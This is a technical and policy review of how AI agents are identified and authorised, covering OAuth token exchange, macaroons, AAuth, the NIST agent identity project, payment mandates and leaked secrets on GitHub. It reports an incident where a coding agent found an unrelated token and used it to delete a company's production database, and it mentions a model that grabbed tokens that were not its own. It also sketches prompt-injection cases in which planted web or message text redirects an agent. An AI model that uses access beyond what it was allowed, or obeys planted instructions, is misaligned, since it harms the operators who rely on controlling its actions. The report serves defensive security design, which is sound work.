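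The agent identifies itself with an ordinary OAuth client identifier and secret. The whole idea depends on the message that would carry the caller's details, but the draft has only the placeholder "Details to be filled in" where that message should be defined. The IETF archived Rosenberg and White's draft as expired in April 2026.

### Three delegations in one token

Suppose the assistant hands its draft report to the reviewing agent, which passes the figures to a fact-checking agent, which looks up a document in the records store. The employee's authority has passed through three programs, but if they all use the employee's token, the store's log shows only the employee. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m., following instructions on a web page. The log shows a legitimate employee running a legitimate export.

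OAuth has had a remedy since January 2020 in the token-exchange standard, RFC 8693. A program sends the authorisation server the token it received, along with a credential of its own, and gets back a new token that names both the person and the program acting for them. In this chain the assistant, the reviewing agent and the fact-checker each make one such exchange. The last token, addressed to the records store, might contain the following:

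```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://records.company.example",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "scope": "records.read",
  "exp": 1796467500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "fact-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "reviewing-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "assistant"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The fields "iss", "aud" and "exp" give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. The top-level "sub" field identifies the employee. The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and each nested "act" identifies the previous one, so the innermost "act" identifies the assistant, which acted first.

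The records store can check the authorisation server's signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for it. It can then rely on the server's statement that the fact-checker is acting for employee 417 with permission to read. It has no independent evidence that the assistant and the reviewing agent were part of the chain, because neither has signed anything in the token. Their names are only as reliable as the server's records. If this is a bearer token, the store also cannot be sure that the fact-checker is the program presenting it.

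Under RFC 8693, only the top-level fields and the current actor may influence the access decision, and earlier actors are listed only for information. Basing access on earlier actors would be risky. If the store accepted any chain that included the trusted assistant, every program that received work from the assistant, even indirectly, would share in that trust. The authorisation server can refuse at each exchange, when the requesting program is the current actor. A company that wants to exclude a suspended agent from its chains therefore has to do so at the authorisation server.

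The record helps investigators, but it doesn't restrict permissions. Under the standard, the authorisation server decides whether each new token permits less than the one before. In the example, the fact-checker can read every record the employee can.

Earlier revisions of AAuth had a similar record, which Hardt removed in September. The argument is that a service can already identify the caller from the signature and can't evaluate parties further up the chain with which it has no relationship. The record also showed the service which tools the user had. In AAuth, the person server authorises every step and does not share the chain. This is better for privacy, but if the records store finds a suspicious request in its log, it needs the person server's cooperation to trace the request's origin.

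Both designs assume that each agent has its own credential, but often it doesn't. At the July WIMSE meeting, Karthik Rampalli presented a draft about sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that launched them, which makes all their requests look alike. According to the IETF's minutes, one participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a key, and another pointed out that OAuth already has ways to prevent sharing. AAuth gives each sub-agent its own key and identifier, but the parent has to request tokens for it, and a sub-agent cannot have its own sub-agents.

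### What Transaction Tokens add

The records store is probably several programs, perhaps a front end, a search index and a file system. If the front end passes the fact-checker's access token to the others, the token may end up in a log or crash report. An attacker who finds it there can use it to send their own requests to the front end.

Transaction Tokens, a draft extension of OAuth, are meant to prevent this. The front end exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that covers only the current request. As Kasselman and colleagues describe it, the issuer adds a unique transaction number, the caller's details and the details of the request, such as a payment amount. The internal programs pass this token along. Nobody can use it as an access token, for a different transaction, or for the same transaction with a changed amount.

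In the report task, the mail service could use a Transaction Token to fix the recipient when the request arrives. If the assistant asks to write to Alice, a compromised program inside the mail service can't change the address to Bob's. But if the planted instruction has already made the assistant ask to write to Bob, the token will contain Bob's address, because Transaction Tokens don't check whether the request was the right one.

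Transaction Tokens also work only within one trust domain. At the July meeting, Paul Carlton said that they do not cover an agent that must use someone's data at several organisations while that person is unreachable. Another participant replied that proposals to extend them across domains already exist. For now, AIMS has the agent exchange its transaction token for a grant that the other organisation's authorisation server accepts.

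### Credentials that can only be narrowed

Another kind of credential lets each holder add restrictions that nobody can remove. Researchers at Google described the best-known design, the macaroon, in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

Suppose the records store has a secret key K. It gives the assistant a macaroon that contains a readable statement and the code s₀. Before passing the macaroon on, the assistant adds a restriction and uses s₀ as the key for a new code. The reviewing agent then does the same with s₁:

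s₀ = HMAC(K, "employee-417 may read records")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the March folder")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only document 12, until 15:00")

The fact-checker receives the statement, both restrictions and s₂, but neither of the earlier codes. The store starts from K, recomputes the three codes, compares the last with s₂ and checks that the request meets every restriction. The fact-checker cannot delete the limit to document 12 and still make the codes match, because that would require s₁, which it cannot derive from s₂. It can add another restriction and pass the macaroon on.

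Here the assistant's restriction to the March folder still applies to the fact-checker two steps later, whereas the nested token only recorded the assistant's part in the chain. Neither agent had to contact an authorisation server to impose the restriction. This comes closer than anything in core OAuth to limiting authority at each step.

A plain macaroon is a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it within its limits. The store also has to understand every restriction in a macaroon and reject the macaroon if it doesn't. The lack of a shared vocabulary is therefore a problem here too, because two companies can only exchange restrictions such as "only the March folder" if they agree on what those mean.

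Hardt has a more basic objection to requiring each step's permissions to be a subset of the previous step's. A flight-booking service has to ask a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor their agent could do directly, so a strict subset rule would block the purchase. Someone at the July WIMSE meeting made the related point that permissions do not always get narrower when a request moves between domains. AAuth therefore limits only a token's lifetime, which cannot outlast that of the token it depends on, and leaves other restrictions to the person server and the service's own policy.

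The objection holds for calls between different kinds of service, but it hardly applies to the fact-checker, which needs only part of the access the assistant already has. A standard could require narrower access in such cases and a separate grant wherever a step needs a new kind of permission.

### The case for reuse

Kasselman and colleagues complain that many teams are designing agent protocols in isolation and reinventing mechanisms they don't know exist. They expect this to lead to incompatible products and duplicated work. NIST, the American standards agency, also prefers to start from existing standards.

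Part of the appeal of reusing existing standards is that the infrastructure is already there. A company that runs SPIFFE for its other programs can extend it to agents, and its services probably accept OAuth tokens already. Years of attacks have also shaped OAuth's rules. When the Model Context Protocol had to guard against mix-up attacks in July, its maintainers could adopt a known remedy. The designers of a new protocol have to discover such flaws for themselves, and AAuth is early in that process. Its September revision introduced person tokens, removed the record of earlier actors and reworked revocation.

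Hardt replies that AAuth reuses a good deal. Its signatures follow HTTP Message Signatures, a published standard, and it takes its scope names and identity fields from OpenID Connect. A service can keep its OAuth system and put AAuth in front of it. Each party can also adopt the protocol on its own, since a service benefits even if it only verifies agents' signatures.

The claim to tested security also applies to only part of AIMS. SPIFFE and core OAuth have long track records, but in July the WIMSE working group's documents on identifiers, credentials, proof tokens and request signatures had not yet received final approval. One participant urged the group to finish them because the planned working group on agent protocols would depend on them. Nobody has yet tested the combination at anything like the scale of its oldest parts.

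### The case for a new protocol

Hardt argues that OAuth's basic assumptions do not fit agents. OAuth is designed for a user who authorises a registered application at a particular server, and for a developer who knows when writing the application which services it will call and with what permissions. An agent finds services while it is running, works across several organisations, and needs decisions long after the user has turned to something else.

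Hardt's main example is the Model Context Protocol, which adopted OAuth and immediately needed dynamic registration. Even with dynamic registration, an agent had a different identifier at each server, and its tokens were still bearer tokens.

Defenders of reuse can answer much of this criticism by pointing to changes already under way. The metadata documents replacing dynamic registration let a client use the same identifier everywhere. Sender-constrained tokens deal with theft, and AIMS relies on existing OAuth documents that let an agent discover authorisation servers while it runs.

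Part of the complaint still holds, because metadata documents do not identify the particular agent that is running. SPIFFE can, but Hardt objects that it works only within a single enterprise. At the July meeting, Arndt Schwenkschuster and AIMS co-author Yaroslav Rosomakho presented a draft on how one trust domain could look up another. The draft would answer part of Hardt's objection if the group adopted it.

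The strongest argument for AAuth is that it provides a way to get the user's consent in the middle of a task. If the employee's consent is needed three services down the chain, the request travels back through each service to the assistant, which passes it to the employee, and the work continues once the employee answers. AIMS has no finished equivalent and acknowledges that such confirmation may need new specifications. It also does not say how a mission becomes a set of permissions. AAuth does address this, by having a person or another AI system compare each request with a paragraph of prose describing the mission. But nobody has shown that such judgements are reliable, and they all depend on a server that Hardt's own draft describes as a high-value target.

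New protocols have a worse record of being adopted. The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP), which the IETF published in October 2024, already bound tokens to keys by default and let clients start without registering. Five months later, the Model Context Protocol added authorisation using OAuth instead. Hardt thinks GNAP left implementers too many choices, whereas AAuth prescribes one token format and one way of proving possession of a key. That may well be an improvement, but it doesn't give anyone with a working OAuth system a reason to switch.

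Reusing existing standards looks like the better approach to agent identity, since the existing parts mostly work and the gaps are specific. The case for reuse is weaker when it comes to the user's intentions, which AIMS leaves out. A mission service could perhaps be added to OAuth without replacing how agents prove who they are, though Hardt doubts that separate extensions would fit together as well as a protocol designed around missions.

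### The meetings of autumn 2026

The OAuth working group met on 14 September to discuss a proposal to tie OAuth tokens to keys using HTTP Message Signatures, Flanagan reports. OAuth already has one method for this, called DPoP. The new proposal would add the signing standard that AAuth uses, which would address one of Hardt's objections without a new protocol.

At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session where they discussed OAuth's client identifier, which has never clearly distinguished a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task, and asks what the service at the other end needs to know about it. Flanagan thinks that services will need different information for different purposes, and that some may not need to identify the agent at all.

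A separate session that week, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), considered a draft charter for further work. The IETF's agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. Mirja Kuehlewind was to explain the difference between logging and auditing, and three speakers were to present use cases: Rosenberg on individual users, Warren Kumari on companies that set up cloud systems, and Nick Steele, a co-author of AIMS, on auditing audio and text.

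Better tracing can reduce the privacy of people who use agents. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record that carried the whole instruction along the delegation chain would reveal far more than a visit to an airline's website does. The airline needs to know that the agent is authorised to book the seat, and it can often confirm this without learning who authorised it or why.

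## The NIST agent identity project and the agents it leaves out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to show companies how far they can use existing standards to identify and authorise AI agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The centre proposed such a project for AI agents in February 2026, and it was still at the planning stage in November.

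### The questions of February 2026

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the idea in a short concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Their long list of questions for the public included how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

Another question was whether access policies can change while an agent is running, for example because it has gained a new tool. Booth and colleagues were particularly interested in agents that combine data. Suppose the employee in the report task may see sales by region and the list of who covers each region, but only managers may see how individual salespeople perform. An assistant that reads both sources can work out the figures the company meant to restrict. The employee had permission for each read, so a service that checks one request at a time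 would allow both.

The paper also covers delegation. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey its intent, and how to tie its identity to that of the person who approves a step. OAuth's nested tokens identify the employee and the agents involved, but they don't resolve the questions about specific actions and intent.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, had already listed delegated authority and access control at scale among the long-term questions. In reply to NIST's paper, the company SpruceID proposed giving each agent a lasting identity tied to the organisation that owns it, and permissions that cover one task and then expire. Auditors could then follow the same agent from task to task. Someone would still have to decide which permissions each task requires.

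### Why the result will be a practice guide

Booth and colleagues list six standards that the project might use. Four are the Model Context Protocol, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. The fifth, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), lets a company create, update and remove accounts across many services at once. Companies use it when an employee joins or leaves, and could also use it to manage agents' accounts. It doesn't authenticate agents or control what they may do.

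The sixth, Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), is the most relevant to the question about changing context. It represents users, files, their attributes and the company's policies as one graph, and events can change the policies. For example, a company could write a rule that removes an assistant's access to outside mail as soon as the assistant opens a confidential record. This works only if the mail service, or something in front of it, checks the graph before acting.

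The planned end product is a practice guide that would describe an example system built in the NCCoE's laboratories and the lessons learned. NIST does not regulate companies, so they could copy the example, adapt it or ignore it. The guide also would not create a new token field or a common format for a permission such as "send this summary to Alice". Competing vendors have to agree on a specification for that, usually through a standards body. NIST plans to share what it learns with those bodies.

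NIST's wider programme also leaves industry to write the standards. In February its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it has three parts: support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST said in its announcement that unless agents are reliable and work with one another's systems, developers could face a fragmented market and slow adoption.

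Another NIST project could have more influence inside the federal government, because federal agencies have to choose security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An "overlay" adapts that catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST is preparing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which will cover both single agents and groups of agents. Attribit reported in a briefing for company boards that NIST had released none of the overlays for agents by March 2026.

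### The five warnings of August

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 27 August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on the public comments and warns against five practices, most of which caused problems long before companies had AI agents.

The first is credential sharing, where people give an agent their own password or login session because it is the quickest way to get it working. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives examples that the foundation's members reported. Private equity firms had AI assistants researching acquisitions under partners' logins, and insurers had agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those claims goes to court, the insurer cannot tell from its log whether a person or a program decided it.

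Fisher and Galluzzo's second warning is about long-lived keys and tokens, which agents carry between tools and which often end up unprotected in settings files and logs. A company that adopts tokens can still have this problem. Members of the OpenID Foundation had seen companies store four-month tokens for agents, and the foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. It also pointed out in March that most direct connections to language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required a static key. A company that had removed every other long-lived key would still have needed one to run the agent's model, or a gateway to keep that key away from the agent.

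The third problem is broad access, which newer protocols alone do not solve. Employees collect permissions as they change jobs, and administrators tend to grant whole roles instead of single actions. A person may never use most of that access, but an agent tries several routes to its goal and may take one that nobody expected. Fisher and Galluzzo mention agents deleting entire datasets. They add that an agent with narrow permissions may still find an abandoned credential and use it to get more access. Limiting the agent's own token is therefore not enough if forgotten credentials remain elsewhere.

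The fourth warning is about agents that run on an employee's computer under that employee's account. Such an agent can open whatever the employee can, and other systems cannot tell the agent from the employee. The company also struggles to keep a central register of its agents. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that developers will keep working this way, and recommend confining the agent to a sandbox.

The last warning is about asking a human to approve each step, a safeguard that many people rely on. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send its owner one login prompt after another until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks too often can lead the user to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, and the record of approvals is then no longer evidence that anyone considered the requests. If the employee has approved forty harmless reads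 in a row, they may well approve the next request too, even though it adds Bob to the recipients.

Questions from an agent can also be dangerous. A dishonest server could ask the user for a password through the Model Context Protocol, although the protocol's guidance to developers is not to request sensitive information this way. To reduce prompts, some AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which the user approves a course of action in advance. These should suit routine work better than tasks whose plan changes along the way.

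### Progress since August

On 15 September, NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which was still a draft when the August post recommended it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) wrote with three colleagues, followed on 27 October. The August post had announced it as a sequel on the principles that durable agent systems need.

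The example system is further off. As of 17 November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come. NIST had released a summary of the comments and was accepting more, with no deadline. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper uses "AI".

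News coverage of the project often puts the number of responses to the concept paper at more than 600. The figure appears in the abstract of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo co-wrote the concept paper and should know the number, but outsiders cannot easily check it because NIST collected the comments by email and the project page gives no total.

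### What respondents asked for

In January, CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had issued a separate request for information on securing AI agents. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the deadline as 9 March. The responses are public. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam's 2026 review for the Technology Policy Institute, reports over 80 substantive comments, although the docket's document numbers run past 530. A large number of responses, such as the 600 for the concept paper, may therefore include far fewer detailed ones.

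Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one, and Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi were among those that did. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the controls respondents recommended most often were a combination of least privilege, isolation and supervision while the agent runs.

Many respondents, including Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike, also wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the language model, such as a recipient check at the mail service. Other filings cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time.

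A large group of respondents wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, with narrow credentials that a company can revoke at machine speed. Others stressed monitoring but conceded that standards for logging agents' actions are immature. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign illustrated the risk with a million-dollar contract renewal that goes through with no checkpoint. Tying approval to the stakes is probably the best answer to approval fatigue, since employees who see only a few prompts, all about serious matters, have a reason to read them.

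The review describes common positions and does not tally every control. Many respondents also sell what they recommend. For example, Okta sells identity management and Splunk sells monitoring. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research centre, also cited the evidence about attacks, which makes the case for rules outside the model stronger than vendor support alone would.

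### Agents from untrusted sources

NIST has limited its project to agents that companies run themselves. Booth and colleagues suggest using them to help staff with everyday work, analyse security information, and develop software. They explicitly leave out external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may cover agents that individuals use or that deal with the public.

The limit makes the project manageable. A company can give its own assistant an identity, restrict its tokens, read its logs and switch it off, but it can do none of this with an agent that a customer sends to its website. Fisher and Galluzzo note that if the customer has given the agent their password, the company may not even be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent.

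But the excluded cases are the ones where a common standard would help most. Inside one company, an administrator can decide what "records.read" means and configure every service to match. If Alice's employer sends its own agent to collect the report, the two companies have no administrator in common, so they have to agree on how the agent proves whom it represents, what it may collect and who can revoke that permission.

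Large organisations face the same difficulty between their own departments. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported Doug Cossa as saying in August that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

The OpenID Foundation describes a longer chain, in which a customer's personal assistant deals with a shop's service agent, which deals with a delivery company's agent. Today companies often handle such connections with lists of partners that they maintain by hand and keys that they exchange separately. The foundation proposes using a trust framework such as OpenID Federation instead. An organisation that both sides trust signs a statement about the shop, and the shop signs a description of its agent, including the agent's keys. The delivery company checks each signature back to the trusted organisation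 and refuses the connection if any check fails.

That would tell the delivery company which shop stands behind the agent, but not whether the agent is behaving well. The foundation gives the example of a tool server that seems harmless at first, supplying a "random fact of the day", and later starts stealing data. Its operator could have had a valid signature throughout.

For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at credentials for agents that would be tied to the user's identity. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo said this work was at an early stage. They expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

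### One purchase under Google's payment protocol

Payment companies have moved faster on external agents, because a shop needs some way to decide whether to accept an order from one. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses "mandates", which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. In the launch version, someone who asks an agent to buy a printer and is present to approve the purchase would go through these steps:

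1. The agent finds a printer and asks the shop for an offer. The shop returns a cart that lists the item, the price and the delivery details, and signs it as a promise to sell on those terms.
2. The user's device displays the cart on a trusted screen that the agent does not control. The user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and a key on the device signs the contents. The result is a cart mandate.
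3. The agent delivers the mandate to the shop, which can check that the user signed exactly what it offered. If the agent has altered the price or the address, the signature no longer matches.
4. A separate payment mandate informs the card network and the user's bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The bank can then approve the payment, decline it or ask for further confirmation.

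A user who will be absent can sign an "intent mandate" beforehand, such as permission to buy a printer of a certain type for up to $200 before Friday. The agent then chooses among the offers. The signature proves that the user set those limits, but not that the agent picked a sensible printer.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a similar system that their company, ChainIT, is promoting. It computes a hash over the payer, the payee, the amount, the expiry time and other details, so any material change produces a different hash. The system reserves the money against the user's or company's budget before the payment, then issues a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. The reservation would prevent the double purchase that Zhou and Zhang described. The agent can pay within its limits without asking anyone, but a person must approve the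 exact transaction if the payee is new or the amount is higher.

Part of this could work for the report, because an outgoing message has a definite sender, recipient and attachment. The employee could sign a hash of all three, and the mail service could refuse any message that didn't match, such as one where the agent had added Bob as a recipient.

Reading the records is harder to authorise this way. Shops and banks already agree on what a payee and an amount are, but companies have no shared definition of "the records relevant to this report". The assistant may need hundreds of reads, and it learns which ones as it goes. A signature for each would bring back approval fatigue, while one signature for all of them would have to be as broad as an ordinary scope. An agent can also reuse a copied record indefinitely, whereas a payment credential can't be reused once the payment goes through. Nor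 can a disclosure be reversed, as a mistaken payment sometimes can.

### What the law requires

No AI law in force in the EU or at federal level in the United States appears to prescribe a method for authorising agents. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to keep logs, allow human oversight and resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. It doesn't require OAuth or any particular kind of token or form of delegation. The Act comes closest to prescribing a method for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

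Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, when a customer pays online, the provider must usually authenticate them in a way that ties the approval to the exact amount and payee, so a code for one payment cannot authorise another. The rule predates AI agents and gives no method for delegating a purchase to one, but it requires the kind of link between approval and transaction that the payment protocols are meant to extend.

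American rules on reporting security incidents also fit agents poorly. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions don't suit incidents where an authorised agent causes the harm. For example, the assistant could send the report to Bob with a valid token without anyone breaking into a system.

NIST's guidance could still become hard to avoid. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, government buyers to write it into contracts, and insurers to consider it when they decide whom to cover. They see a risk to competition because several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity, and whichever one NIST chose would become the default. A practice guide showing more than one way to build the system would reduce that risk. ACT, an association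 of app developers, was the only respondent to raise the issue directly. It warned that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources could shut out small developers.

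## Leaked keys on public GitHub: finding secrets before they are misused

Secret scanning, the first of the four layers of control, looks for long-lived keys that developers have left where other people can read them. The largest recent count of these keys covers GitHub, the biggest site for storing and sharing code, where anyone can read and copy public projects.

### What GitGuardian counted

Developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub projects in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools that find secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large. The company monitored about 1.94 billion commits (saved changes to a project) and counted passwords, API keys, private keys and other credentials written directly into files.

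Just over half of the secrets had a format specific to a particular service. The others, such as passwords, have no fixed format, so GitGuardian uses machine learning to discard strings that only look like secrets. The total depends a good deal on this filter. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024 (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026), but lowered the figure to 21 million after running an improved filter over its older data. *API Secrets* also cautions that such counts are incomplete and that a detected key may no longer have worked.

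Commits increased by 43%, faster than secrets did, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than the year before. The rise in secrets therefore doesn't show that developers became more careless. GitGuardian partly credits the lower rate to GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads that contain recognisable keys.

Leaks of keys for AI services grew by 81%, to about 1.28 million, though growth in the number of people using these services could explain much of the increase. The leaks included 113,000 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek. GitHub's push protection tends to miss a new provider's keys until GitHub adds their format.

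GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where Skverer had already found static keys to be common. The company confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. Secrets leak partly because developers follow setup guides for several popular MCP servers, put a key directly into a settings file, and then upload that file with the rest of the project.

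The report also says that commits written with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked secrets about twice as often as the average commit (3.2% against 1.5%). But from April these commits were about twice as long, which could explain most of the difference. By December their leak rate had fallen to roughly that of human-written commits.

Independent evidence on GitHub as a whole is older. In 2019 Meli and colleagues found credentials in more than 100,000 projects, with thousands of new ones appearing every day, according to *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026). *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million websites instead of GitHub and found 1,748 keys for 14 services, counting only keys confirmed to be working.

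### Following one key through a scan

Suppose the assistant in the report task logs in to the mail system with a long-lived key from its settings file, and a developer uploads that file to GitHub by mistake.

A scanner has to read more than the current files. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, so a key that a developer deletes is still in the history. Keys also turn up in build logs, agents' settings and chat. In GitGuardian's figures for leaks inside companies, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys to fix urgent problems. People also paste keys into chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) checked 209 suspicious coding conversations by hand and found real keys in 111.

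The scanner first looks for known key formats. For example, Stripe's live secret keys begin with "sk_live", and many of Amazon's key identifiers begin with "AKIA". An Amazon credential also has a second, secret part, which the scanner must find.

The mail key has no such prefix, so the scanner tests how random it looks. A common measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum covers each distinct character. H is measured in bits per character. In "abababababababab", each of two characters makes up half the string, so H = 1. In "k7Qz2mXv9RbT4wLp", sixteen different characters appear once each, so H = log₂ 16 = 4. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 bits per character would flag only the second string.

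However, entropy ignores the order of the characters, so "abcdefghijklmnop" also scores 4. It works badly for passwords people make up. "password123" scores 3.28 and the ordinary word "configuration" scores 3.24, so a threshold low enough to catch the password would flag much harmless text. Scanners therefore also consider the context, such as whether the string follows a label like "api_key".

Next, the scanner sends the service a harmless request to check whether the key still works. For Amazon keys, the scanner only looks up which account the key belongs to. If the service accepts the key, the key is live. A refusal is harder to interpret because the key may work only from inside the company's network or with an identifier that the scanner didn't find.

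Someone then has to find out who owns the key and which programs use it. The owner creates a new key, installs it in each of those programs, checks that they still work and revokes the old one. This order avoids an outage but leaves the old key usable in the meantime. If strangers may already have copied the key, it is usually safer to revoke it at once, even if the assistant then can't send mail for an hour.

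Deleting the file, or even the whole project, doesn't revoke the keys in it, and other users may have made their own copies. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 520 skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents) that exposed credentials. After the researchers reported the problem, developers removed the keys from 107 projects, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies.

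### False alarms and missed keys

Demir and colleagues started with about two million possible keys and could confirm fewer than one in a thousand. Nearly all the others matched a single pattern, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters, which fits some GitHub tokens but also many tracking numbers and file fingerprints. It produced 1.9 million matches but only 119 working tokens. The messaging service Telegram gives its tokens a more distinctive format, and 186 of 219 matches worked. For Stripe and OpenAI, most failed matches were well-formed keys that someone had already revoked.

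GitGuardian argues that if security teams try to reduce false alarms by dealing only with confirmed keys, they will miss 46% of the secrets it rates as critical, because no automatic check exists for them. The rating is the company's own, but a leak at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supports the argument.

A CISA contractor put internal files, including a private key, in a public GitHub project. Standard scanners label that key like any other private key, according to Ayrey in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*. Ayrey's team could establish that it gave control over settings across an entire CISA organisation on GitHub only by combining it with an identifier from a second file. Another credential had been encoded twice, which GitHub's own scanner doesn't undo. Ayrey created TruffleHog, a scanner that does, and so has an interest in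 pointing this out.

Other keys never appear in the source code that a company scans. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the keys exposed in websites' JavaScript were in bundles, the combined files that build tools produce before a site goes live. These tools sometimes copy a private key from the developer's settings into the public file. One developer in the study said they had scrambled a key mainly to stop scanners from flagging it.

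### Agents that find keys by themselves

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) points out that when an agent runs on a developer's computer, any program it starts can also read the credentials there. In late 2025, attackers in a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2 hid malicious code in software packages and collected secrets from thousands of machines. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 of these machines, most of them automated build servers, and found 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

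In April 2026 an agent found and used such a credential at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was a Cursor coding assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched the code for a way to do this, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which destroyed the company's production database.

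heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the last available backup was three months old. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete data. A scan could have found the token beforehand, but PocketOS had stored it where it was on purpose, so a reviewer might well have seen the alert and left the token in place.

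Anthropic had seen related behaviour during an internal pilot of the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". The American Bazaar reported that in one case the model used a GitHub token that wasn't its own. An agent is already inside a company's systems, so it may come across a forgotten key while trying to finish its task, without having to break in first as an ordinary intruder would.

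Agents can also spread the keys they read. In 394 of the 520 leaky skills, the credential appeared in printed output, which the agent's software passed to the language model as text. The model can then repeat it in a message. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched the pattern of an API key, though they may not all be real keys.

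### Most leaked keys go on working

A scan achieves little unless someone revokes the keys it finds, and often nobody does. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed were working in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked. A heading in GitGuardian's report applies this figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, which overstates it because many of those may never have worked.

Ayrey's company followed 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub and found that 74% were still valid after a month. Owners who revoked a key almost always did so within three days. These findings come from different samples, but together they suggest that an owner who doesn't act in the first few days probably never will.

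Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches gives a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). However, the chart that GitGuardian reproduces from the report covers only 141 cases, and the median probably leaves out keys that nobody ever replaced.

Warning website operators about exposed keys helps, but more operators remove the key from their site than revoke it. Demir and colleagues emailed the operators of affected websites and checked the keys every day. After two weeks, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the sites, whereas normally only about 10% disappear in the first month. Only 26% of the keys had stopped working by then, and about 44% after nearly six months.

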